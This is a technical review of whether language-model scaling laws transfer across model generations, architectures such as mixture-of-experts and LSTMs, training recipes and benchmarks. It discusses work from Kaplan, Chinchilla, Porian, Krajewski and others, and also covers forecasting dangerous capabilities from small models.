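Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked whether a fit that predicts ability from compute still holds as models change (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*). Using thousands of open models, they estimated the score that 98% of fine-tuned models fall below at each amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary on models from one period and tested it on models from the next, mostly a few months later.

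On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A fit would meet this standard even if 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice the intended share. Zhang and colleagues compared only models within the same range of compute, so the test measures drift over time, not extrapolation to larger models. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

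The boundary for difficult mathematics problems kept rising. When Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, it had risen mainly at high levels of compute and changed little at low levels. A constant correction estimated from small models would have missed this improvement. In a separate fit by model size and date, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on these problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU and one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of that increase probably reflects extra compute, since newer models of a given size usually train on more text, but small drifts between neighbouring periods can also add up.

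Zhang and colleagues expect that a new type of architecture could raise the boundary at a given level of compute. More new models than intended would then exceed the old boundary, and researchers would know to refit it. Epoch AI's separate trend for reasoning models is a refit of this kind. But researchers would get this warning only after developers had released the stronger models, which is a drawback for safety.

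In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) questions what the capability factors measure. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns applied the method of Ruan and colleagues to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. The first factor always explained at least 73% of the variation, and Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. In a typical case, size accounted for about 53% of the variation in that factor, leaving nearly half to other causes.

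Kearns then built an alternative in which size influences several separate abilities and each benchmark measures them with some error. Kearns used both methods to predict the best models' scores on a task that had not been used to estimate the abilities. The alternative had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.561. The capability factors therefore contain much more information than size does, even if the first factor is a poor measure of any particular skill.

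If one general factor dominates, the fit could mispredict how a new architecture does on particular tasks. Suppose a state-space model matches a transformer on most benchmarks but is worse at recalling exact details from a long text. If few of the benchmarks test recall, the two models get similar factors, and the shared curve predicts similar scores on every other task, even those that depend on recall. Refitting t and u would not correct this, because the error is in w. Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first of their own three factors clearly rose with compute, so a forecast from compute may predict a model's overall level much better than its particular strengths.

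### Abilities that small models do not show

Critics can object that safety outcomes are harder to refit than loss. A developer can measure loss on even a tiny training run, but a dangerous ability may be missing from every model that is cheap to train. The developer would then measure only zeros, which can't determine the constants.

Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve and reaches 50% at 10,000 times C0. Suppose also that the odds of success rise by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, for every tenfold increase in compute. The success rate is then 0.03% at C0, 1.8% at 100 times C0 and 98% at a million times C0. In 100 attempts, the model at C0 would almost certainly fail every time, and the model at 100 times C0 would have a 16% chance of failing every time. A developer might reasonably conclude that the ability was absent. In 10,000 attempts, the two models would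 succeed about 3 and 180 times, enough for a rough estimate of the curve. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly have therefore been improving gradually, at success rates too low for small tests to detect. But 10,000 attempts at a long task may cost more than the small training runs did.

A developer could avoid this problem by taking w and v from older models that do show the dangerous ability and measuring only the new architecture's capability factors, using ordinary benchmarks on which small models already score above zero. The best evidence for this approach comes from the emergent tasks, where Ruan and colleagues could often use models only slightly better than chance to forecast where performance would rise sharply. With dozens of models at different levels, the apparent jumps became smooth but steep curves.

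The evidence is weaker for the abilities that matter most to safety. On another emergent task, converting text into phonetic symbols, the prediction did not exactly match the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not have covered the necessary skill. Dangerous abilities may well depend on specialized skills too, such as finding flaws in software. The agent tasks are a closer comparison, but that test used only a handful of GPT and Claude models from 2023.

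Borrowing w and v also assumes that they hold for the new architecture, and the developer can't check this with small models if they never succeed at the task. In the example above, an error of one unit in v would change a predicted success rate of 50% to 27% or 73%, the same effect as a threefold error in compute. The developer would discover the error only by training a model large enough to have the ability, but the forecast was supposed to come before that expensive and possibly dangerous step.

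The evidence is weaker still for refusals. Ruan and colleagues studied models with fairly simple prompts and left fine-tuning to later work, and Kearns points out that the 19 tasks in that study do not assess safety or alignment. Refusal rates depend heavily on fine-tuning, so two models with identical capability factors can refuse very different shares of harmful requests. A developer would have to measure the effect of refusal training directly on the new architecture. Unlike a rare dangerous ability, refusals can at least appear in small models.

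## The view that each fit holds only for its own setup

A more sceptical view is that a fit describes one combination of architecture, data, training recipe and test, and that changing any of them can shift the constants or even make the equation stop fitting. If so, a different learning rate or a reworded benchmark could make a fit as inaccurate as a new architecture could. Refitting on a few small models would also help less than it seems to, because the large model is rarely trained with exactly the same recipe.

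### Ten architectures under one recipe

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same web text for the same number of steps (about 524,000) with the same optimizer settings, then fine-tuned the models on tests of language understanding. For each design, they fitted a straight line to loss against the logarithm of compute, so the slope is the fall in loss for each tenfold increase in compute.

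| Design | Loss, tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer (layout found by automated search) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (combines several output softmaxes) | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture-of-experts) | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |
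| Performer (cheaper approximation of attention) | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.25 |

The best design changed with size, so comparing only the small models would have led to the wrong choice for larger ones. The Evolved Transformer slightly beat the plain transformer at the smallest size and lost to it at every larger one. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, it was 0.9 points ahead at the small size and 3.5 points behind at the base size.

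The plain transformer had the steepest slope of all the designs. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, had the lowest, at 0.08. As ALBERT grew, its loss improved slightly, but its score on GLUE, an easier set of language tests, fell from 73.7 to 62.9.

These slopes are weaker evidence about scaling exponents than they look. If reducible loss R falls as C^-c, the line of loss against the logarithm of compute has a slope of about 2.3cR, so a design with a lower loss has a flatter line even when its exponent is the same. The mixture of softmaxes beat the plain transformer at all five sizes but had a lower slope. The Switch slope depends heavily on the largest model, which did worse than the second largest and which Tay and colleagues say they scaled badly.

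Performer is a better candidate for a changed exponent. Its loss was 0.41 higher than the plain transformer's at the smallest size and 0.55 higher at the large size. If the two architectures shared a floor and an exponent, the gap would have shrunk.

Loss also predicted test scores poorly across designs. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, reached a loss of 1.61, the same as the large plain transformer. But it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, while the plain transformer scored 78.3.

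### Benchmarks that lose their trend

Fits from loss to test scores can fail even among plain transformers. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and judged that scores improved smoothly with pretraining loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, varied widely around the trend, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. They defined these categories informally, so another reader might classify some tasks differently.

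They then compared those results with a second set of models, built by Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tasks that both studies had used. The two studies shared some training data but differed in architectural details, prompts and the number of worked examples in each prompt. On three of the ten tasks, the trend changed:

- CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in the second study but rose and fell in the first.
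- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in the first study and none in the second.
- MMLU scores rose in both, with very different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

Some of these results do not count against transfer. The BoolQ trend disappeared because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of losses, which is a fault in the sample. The CommonsenseQA questions had fewer answer choices in the first study, so the two groups of models were not given quite the same test. But a forecaster could easily make either mistake, and the test software can also be wrong. For another task, SIQA, one package contained incorrect answers, and the team left the task out of their analysis.

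The text used to measure loss also mattered, even when the models and their test scores stayed the same. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss. On a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

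### One architecture, two sets of constants

Two famous scaling laws disagree even though both describe dense transformers, so they serve as a control case. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Under the older law, a 1,000-fold increase in compute calls for a model about 155 times larger, trained on 6.5 times as much text. With an exponent of 0.49, it calls for a model about 30 times larger, trained on about 34 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues count the switch to the newer rule as a gain in compute efficiency in its own right.

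Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely fallen when a short run should have ended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations in more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's law with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one factor at a time on two datasets.

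| Setup, with each correction added to the last | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. The output layer, which turns the network's result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, accounted for about 10% of the compute in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 setup gave every model a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For the small models, this was longer than the best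 complete training run, so they needed extra text to get through it. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters out of its parameter counts. These parameters form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In the Chinchilla designs, the table makes up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but less than 5% of one with a billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla equation to calculate losses for models as small as Kaplan's, then left out the embeddings and fitted the exponent again. They got 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five tiny models and fitted the exponent to the same models twice, getting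 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The exponent for loss had differed even more, at 0.057 in the older law and 0.155 to 0.178 in the newer one. The older equation's lack of a floor term contributed to this gap as well. When Pearce and Song fitted that equation to the same artificial data, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. The choice of equation also affects predictions. Kricheli and colleagues fitted both equations to runs with fixed ratios of data to size, then predicted losses at other ratios. The Chinchilla form explained 78% of the variation on average and the older form 50%, though part of the older form's shortfall came from fits in which the optimizer left some constants at their starting values.

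In the control case, two careful teams got very different constants for the same kind of model, so the setup clearly matters. But once Porian and colleagues had fixed the identifiable errors, their exponent agreed with Chinchilla's on both datasets, despite different data and software. This agreement would be unlikely if every fit held only for its own setup.

### What a fair test has to hold fixed

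Some failures blamed on architecture may therefore come from the recipe. A study that gave two designs unsuitable warm-ups, or counted their parameters differently, could find two exponents where there is only one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows that multiplying every parameter count by the same number changes only A and leaves the exponent a almost unchanged, so this kind of counting error will look like an offset shift. Adding the same number to every count will look like a new exponent, because the addition is large for a small model and negligible for a large one. With additions and subtractions of up to 40 million parameters, the fitted a ranged from 0.199 to 0.481.

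A fair test has to hold the recipe fixed, but identical settings can still favour one design. Tay and colleagues gave every design the same learning-rate schedule, closely following the setup of T5, an earlier Google transformer, and the plain transformer had the steepest slope. That might be a real advantage, or the settings might have suited it best. A fairer test would hold the data, the counting rule and the tuning procedure fixed, and let each design have its own best learning rate.

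Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran a similar test on a small change of architecture. Transformers include normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and designers can put these layers before or after each main operation. The team trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 random combinations of settings for each size and design. They fitted a law to the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest. The experiment used about as much compute as a handful of training runs of a billion-parameter model.

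Putting normalization first worked better across the sizes tested. Beyond that range, the other design appeared to overtake it eventually if each design was assumed to have its own fitted floor, but not if the two were assumed to share one.

### Small models and noisy tests

Defenders of scaling laws can reply that most of these failures involve small models, where tuning matters most. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, shorter warm-up and better tuning each improved the loss by up to 0.5 at the lowest compute and by very little at the highest. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law in their small models when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They also tried six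 ways of counting parameters, and all gave usable predictions of loss. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, since fits using either count can predict loss well even when their exponents differ.

The reply is right about the cause, but it gives a forecaster only limited reassurance, because the constants come from small models. Porian and colleagues note that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla fit, a model of that size should be trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens. So an error made mostly with small models affected a model a hundred times larger than any in the original study.

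Some new designs may remain hard to tune as they grow. Models with normalization after each operation became only slightly less sensitive to their settings as they grew. Some of the failures that Tay and colleagues found also appeared at larger sizes. The loss of a design based on lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens, fell only from 1.76 to 1.75 as the model grew from 741 million to 2.3 billion parameters. Small size alone can't explain that result, though poor tuning still could.

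The complaint about noisy tests has better support. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured 465 models on 30 benchmarks and found that noisier benchmarks had larger scaling-law errors. Some subsets with fewer than half the questions gave better predictions than the full tests, so a few of the 28 irregular tasks might well become predictable with better measurement.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores directly from compute with the equation

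-log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. On 12 benchmarks, the equation predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. They left out runs that scored within five points of chance when estimating the constants, so the method needs models that already have some of the ability.

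These results show that benchmark scores can be predictable, at least over a fairly short extrapolation, but not that the constants transfer. Krajewski and colleagues used one transformer design and, for this equation, a fixed 20 training tokens per parameter. A sceptic would expect good predictions under those conditions and ask for the same test on a second architecture, with A and α unchanged.

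## Whether scaling exponents change in mixture-of-experts models

The change from dense to mixture-of-experts models is the best-documented change of architecture, because several teams have trained both kinds on the same data. Later work overturned a forecast from one of the earliest large studies.

### A predicted limit on the value of experts

At DeepMind, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and fitted the equation

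log L = a log N + b log X + c log N log X + d

N is the number of parameters active for each token, and X is the number of experts, corrected when that number is very small or very large. Logarithms are to base 10. The third term lets the benefit of adding experts depend on the size of the model. For the best of three routing methods, a was -0.082, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009.

The sum b + c log N determines how much adding experts changes the loss. At one billion active parameters it is -0.027, so doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by about 1.9%. That reduction falls to 0.6% at 100 billion and to zero near a trillion. Using the unrounded constants, Clark and colleagues calculated that adding experts would stop helping at 937 billion active parameters for this routing method, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two. The third term also lowers the size exponent from about 0.08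 for a dense model to 0.066 for one with 64 experts.

The largest limit was more than 100 times the size of any base model Clark and colleagues tested, and every model in the main series had trained on 130 billion tokens. They warned that the limits depended on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with more training. A small side experiment was consistent with this: when they trained a model with 15 million active parameters on four times as much text, its loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts.

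Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (a separate study from the Apple one on benchmark scores), varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which Clark and colleagues had kept equal to an ordinary feed-forward network. Granularity, G, is the number of times smaller an expert is than that network. A model with granularity 8 sends each token to eight experts of one-eighth the size, so the number of active parameters stays the same. Their equation is

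L = E + (g/G^γ + A)/N^a + B/D^b

where N is now the total number of parameters, and g and γ describe the benefit of finer experts. The size exponent a was 0.126 for dense models and 0.115 for mixture-of-experts models, while the data exponent b was 0.127 and 0.147, respectively.

These exponents explain most of the disagreement. If training length is fixed and only the model grows, the gap narrows, as Clark and colleagues had found, because the dense model has a steeper size exponent. If the data grow too, the mixture-of-experts model gains from its steeper data exponent. Krajewski and colleagues estimated that, when model size and data are both chosen optimally, a dense model needs 20 times more compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations, and over 40 times more at 10^25. They concluded that experts help at every size.

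They also say that dense models would eventually outperform mixture-of-experts models if training length stayed fixed, but their constants do not support this. At 130 billion tokens and granularity 8, the mixture-of-experts advantage from the size term shrinks from 0.08 at one billion active parameters to 0.01 at 100 billion, but the advantage from the data term stays at 0.32, so the gap never closes. The form of the 2022 equation may explain the rest of the discrepancy, because it has no floor on loss. If experts always cut reducible loss by 10%, the percentage cut in total loss would still shrink as models grow, because reducible loss becomes a smaller part of the total. Fitting an equation without a floor would make this look like a fading benefit, and extrapolating the fit would take the benefit to zero.

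The newer forecast extrapolates even further than the earlier one. The largest mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which roughly 86 million were active, so no run used more than about 7 × 10^19 operations. The reversal is convincing evidence that the earlier fit left out important variables, but the 40-fold figure is not well tested.

Developers have since built much larger models. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues compare with their law, has 671 billion parameters but activates only tens of billions on each token. Developers evidently find experts worthwhile at that scale, but the model is no evidence against the old limit of 937 billion, which applied to active parameters.

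### Dividing compute between size and data

If the exponents for model size and data change, so does the best way to divide a compute budget between them. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared dense models of up to 7 billion parameters with mixture-of-experts models of up to 3 billion active parameters, in which each token used three of eight experts. It measured model scale as compute per token, which avoids having to choose between counting active and total parameters. For dense models, the best model scale grew with compute C as C^0.507 and the best amount of data as C^0.493. For mixture-of-experts models, the exponents were 0.590 for model scale and 0.410 for data.

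Suppose a developer has found the best small mixture-of-experts model, with one billion active parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and now has 1,000 times as much compute.

| | Dense exponents | Mixture-of-experts exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute per token | 33× | 59× |
| Growth in training tokens | 30× | 17× |
| Resulting active parameters (approximate) | 33 billion | 59 billion |
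| Resulting training tokens | 603 billion | 340 billion |

A developer who used the dense exponents would build a model a little over half the best size and train it on 77% too much text. The loss would rise only slightly, because it changes slowly near the best split of compute between model size and training text. With the mixture-of-experts exponents of Krajewski and colleagues, this mistake raises reducible loss by about 0.3%, which about 4% more compute would offset. With exponents as large as Chinchilla's, it raises reducible loss by 1.6%, which 10% more compute would offset. The extra 263 billion tokens could be a bigger problem if good text is scarce.

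The flatness of the loss also makes these exponents hard to measure. Wang and colleagues' two data exponents differ by less than those of the 2020 and Chinchilla laws, which both describe dense models. One dense series from DeepSeek had an exponent of 0.422, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' mixture-of-experts value. So only comparisons within a single study are of much use here.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, made such a comparison using more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. The paper shares many authors with the 2024 granularity study, so the two are not fully independent. Its recommendation to use more data for mixture-of-experts models seems at first to contradict the advice of Wang and colleagues. At 10^20 operations, its fit gives 17 billion tokens for a model with eight experts and 9.7 billion for a dense one.

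At 10^22 operations, however, the recommendations are 115.8 and 88.6 billion, so the extra data falls from 75% to 31%. The implied data growth exponents are 0.48 for dense models, 0.42 with eight experts and 0.37 with 32. The mixture-of-experts model needs more data at small scale, but its data requirement grows more slowly. If both trends continued, the two recommendations would meet just below 10^24 operations, and beyond that the mixture-of-experts model would need less data than the dense one. A developer who corrected only for the offset at small scale would then use too much data at large scale.

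### Exponents in upcycled models

Developers can also make a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense one. In this method, called upcycling, they copy the dense model's feed-forward network into every expert and continue training. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, fitted the loss as

L = A × D1^-p × D2^(-q + r log D1) + E

where D1 is the number of tokens used to train the dense model and D2 is the number used after upcycling. The term with r means that the more text the dense model has seen, the more slowly the upcycled model improves. They suggest that copies of a well-trained network are harder to turn into specialists.

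For a dense model with 100 million parameters, the exponents depended mainly on how many experts were active:

| Experts | Active experts | p (dense training data) | q (data after upcycling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Activating a second expert appears to cut the data exponent by a third, but there is good reason to doubt this. All four designs start from the same dense models, and upcycling initially preserves the dense model's output. The loss should therefore depend on D1 in the same way in every row when D2 is close to zero, but p ranges from 0.18 to 0.29.

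The constant E could explain the difference. These fits cover a single model size, so E includes the loss caused by that size as well as the text's irreducible loss. A model with two active experts has 1.75 times as many active parameters as a model with one, so its E should be lower, and a lower E makes the fitted exponent smaller. Liew and colleagues also fitted the eight-expert design with two active experts across several model sizes, with the irreducible loss fixed at 0.165. In that fit p was 0.043 and q was 0.085, less than half the values in the table, so the choice of fit changed the exponents more than the second expert did.

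Comparisons between fits with the same floor are more informative. With the floor again at 0.165, the data exponent was 0.088 for dense models and 0.161 for mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. The size exponents were 0.116 and 0.080, respectively. These changes are in the same direction as those Krajewski and colleagues found, but much larger. Liew and colleagues point out that the earlier study used dense models of at most 85 million parameters and, unlike theirs, did not tune the learning rate for each size.

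The upcycled model's exponent of 0.085 is also about half that of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same dataset. A fit for mixture-of-experts models may therefore fail even on a model with the same architecture if that model was trained differently.

### Active and total parameters

A changed exponent could also come from counting the wrong parameters. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives an upper bound on a mixture-of-experts model's error that has the same exponents as the bound for dense models, provided N counts only active parameters. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the bound is

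N^(-2s/d) + N/n + R/n

where n is the number of training examples, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data and s measures how smooth the target function is. The first term is the error from limited size. With s = 2 it becomes N^(-4/d), the rate that Sharma and Kaplan derived for dense networks. The second term is the error from estimating N parameters with limited data, and the last is the cost of learning where to send tokens. R grows only with the logarithm of the total number of experts.

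The proof fixes the router's choices, which turns the model into an ordinary network with only the active parameters, and then allows for every possible set of choices. The resulting bound covers the worst case, and a real model could improve faster, so the theory can't show that real dense and mixture-of-experts models have the same exponents.

In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments, adding experts had an important benefit that the bound does not capture. With four active experts, increasing the total from 16 to 64 reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the routing term in the bound increased. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this improvement to experts specializing, which the proof does not cover. The experiments were also tiny, with at most 800,000 training tokens in the tests of data scaling.

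Whether the choice between counting total and active parameters affects the exponent depends on how a series of models grows. If every model has the same number of experts and the same number active, total parameters are a fixed multiple of active parameters, so switching from one count to the other changes only the constant in front of the size term. In Liew and colleagues' design, which has eight experts with two active, the constant changes by 11%.

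The exponent does change if models become sparser as they grow. Under the law of Zhao and colleagues, the best share of parameters to activate, ignoring compute, falls from 40% at 30 billion total parameters to 22% at 671 billion. Between those sizes, total parameters grow 22-fold but active parameters only 12-fold. If loss depended only on active parameters, with an exponent of 0.12, a fit to total parameters would give about 0.097. A forecaster who fitted the headline sizes of published models with different sparsity could easily underestimate the exponent in this way.

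Neither count is enough on its own, because adding experts lowers the loss even when the active size stays fixed. The newer laws therefore include more variables, but they disagree about what those variables change. Ludziejewski and colleagues use active parameters and let both exponents vary with the logarithm of the number of experts. Zhao and colleagues use active and total parameters together:

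L = K(1/N^a + k/Na^a + h × Na/N) + A/N^a + B/D^b + c/Na^a + E

Here N is total parameters, Na is active parameters, and K depends on the number of active experts and the fraction of them that are shared. The exponents a and b are the same for every layout. When the active share Na/N is fixed, the term containing h stops shrinking and adds to the floor. If this is correct, a researcher who assumes all layouts have the same floor could mistake a difference in floors for a difference in exponents.

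The law fitted by Zhao and colleagues predicted loss with an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for earlier laws refitted to the same runs. It was fitted to models with at most 3.4 billion total parameters and predicted the loss of models with up to 9 billion. This is good evidence that the extra variables matter, though an equation with a dozen constants has an advantage over simpler ones. The results also conflict with the granularity study on expert size. Zhao and colleagues find that about seven active experts are best at any scale, while Krajewski and colleagues recommend between 8 and 64, with more at larger budgets.

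In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) object that each variable added to a scaling law brings new constants, with too few experiments to determine them. Across more than 670 models, they treated compute per token, active parameters and total parameters as three separate quantities. Three of their designs used nearly the same compute per token but had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. With 288 experts, eight of them active, the best amount of data grew with compute C as C^0.456. The range of nearly optimal designs widened with scale, so errors in the layout may matter less for large models.

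### Evidence for a real change in the exponents

The table below collects the within-study comparisons. Where a study gives exponents for size and data but not for compute, the missing values follow from the standard equation.

| Study | Data growth exponent, dense | Data growth exponent, mixture-of-experts | Compute exponent for loss, dense | Compute exponent for loss, mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
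| Krajewski and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Liew and colleagues, trained from scratch | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 experts | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | – |

In all four studies, the optimal amount of training data grows more slowly with compute for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models. Counting the wrong parameters can't explain this, because each comparison keeps the number of experts fixed or measures model size by compute per token. The most likely explanation is that the size exponent is lower relative to the data exponent in mixture-of-experts models. It is therefore probably wrong to recommend the dense-model split of compute between model size and data for every architecture, though the size of the correction is uncertain.

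The two changes nearly cancel for loss as a function of compute. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models grows by a factor of only about 1.2 under the exponents of Krajewski and colleagues, and about 1.9 under those of Liew and colleagues. The doubling from 20-fold to 40-fold in the granularity study comes more from finer experts and from routing taking a smaller share of compute at scale than from different exponents. A forecaster who predicts loss from compute can therefore treat the switch to a fixed expert layout as close to an offset shift, at least over a few orders of magnitude, but a developer who has to choose model size and data separately needs to refit the scaling law.

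Poor tuning remains a possible cause of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models prefer larger learning rates than dense models at the same loss, but Liew and colleagues found that the best rates for their mixture-of-experts models were equal to or lower than those for the dense models they were based on. The two comparisons differ somewhat, but they show that no simple rule for adjusting a dense model's training recipe is reliable.

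A factorial experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would train dense models and models with 8 and 64 experts at two active sizes and two amounts of data, with the larger size and amount 30 times the smaller, and tune every combination separately. If adding experts cut reducible loss by the same percentage in all four combinations of size and data, the dense exponents would hold for active parameters and experts would change only the offset. If the percentage changed when the model grew but not when the data grew, the size exponent would depend on the number of experts. The reverse result would suggest that the data exponent does.

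The differences could be small. The exponents from Krajewski and colleagues imply that a 30-fold increase in model size would move the two architectures' size terms apart by 4%, and a 30-fold increase in data would move their data terms apart by 7%. The exponents from Liew and colleagues imply 13% and 28%. Researchers would need repeated runs to measure the smaller changes, and runs at a third, larger scale to check whether a difference in floors had produced them.

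## Whether scaling exponents change in recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent and state-space models are a harder test for fits made on transformers than mixture-of-experts models are, because they replace attention rather than keeping it. The clearest evidence of a changed exponent comes from the LSTM, the oldest of these designs.

### LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers (1.6 to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (1.6 to 20.5 million) on C4, using the same tokenizer and 40 training tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short trial runs, then fitted how the best rate changes with size. They fitted reducible loss as a power law in compute, using only the lowest losses at each level of compute.

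| Model | Compute exponent | Constant | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 19.3% |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 18.5% |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 14.3% |

The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001. The transformer's advantage is 7.9-fold at a total loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at 4.4. The exponents imply that this advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

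The changes made to transformers after 2017, by contrast, shifted the offset, and by less than separate tests suggested. Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on a 3.6-million-parameter model. A newer position encoding improved efficiency by 44%, and moving the normalization layers from after each main operation to before it improved efficiency by 87%. Multiplying all the separate gains together predicts a 3.4-fold improvement, far more than the 1.33-fold difference between the modern and 2017-style transformers. Replacing the optimizer with an older one reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.67 and hardly changed the exponent.

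The LSTM result may not conflict with the shared exponents that Hestness and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues found, because neither team compared a purely recurrent model with a pure transformer. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent language models with each other, and the hybrid translation model that Bansal and colleagues tested still had a transformer encoder. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, did compare the two and also found a steeper exponent for transformers.

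Two differences in setup are better reasons to doubt that recurrence itself causes the gap. The LSTMs grew only in width and always had one layer, while the transformers also grew deeper, from 2 layers at a width of 32 to 16 at a width of 256. Adding a layer alone doesn't help, since a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had an even lower exponent. The LSTM's training signal also reached back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a sequence. If extra data helps mainly by letting a model use more distant context, as Cagnetta and colleagues argue, this restriction would hurt the LSTM more as the loss fell.

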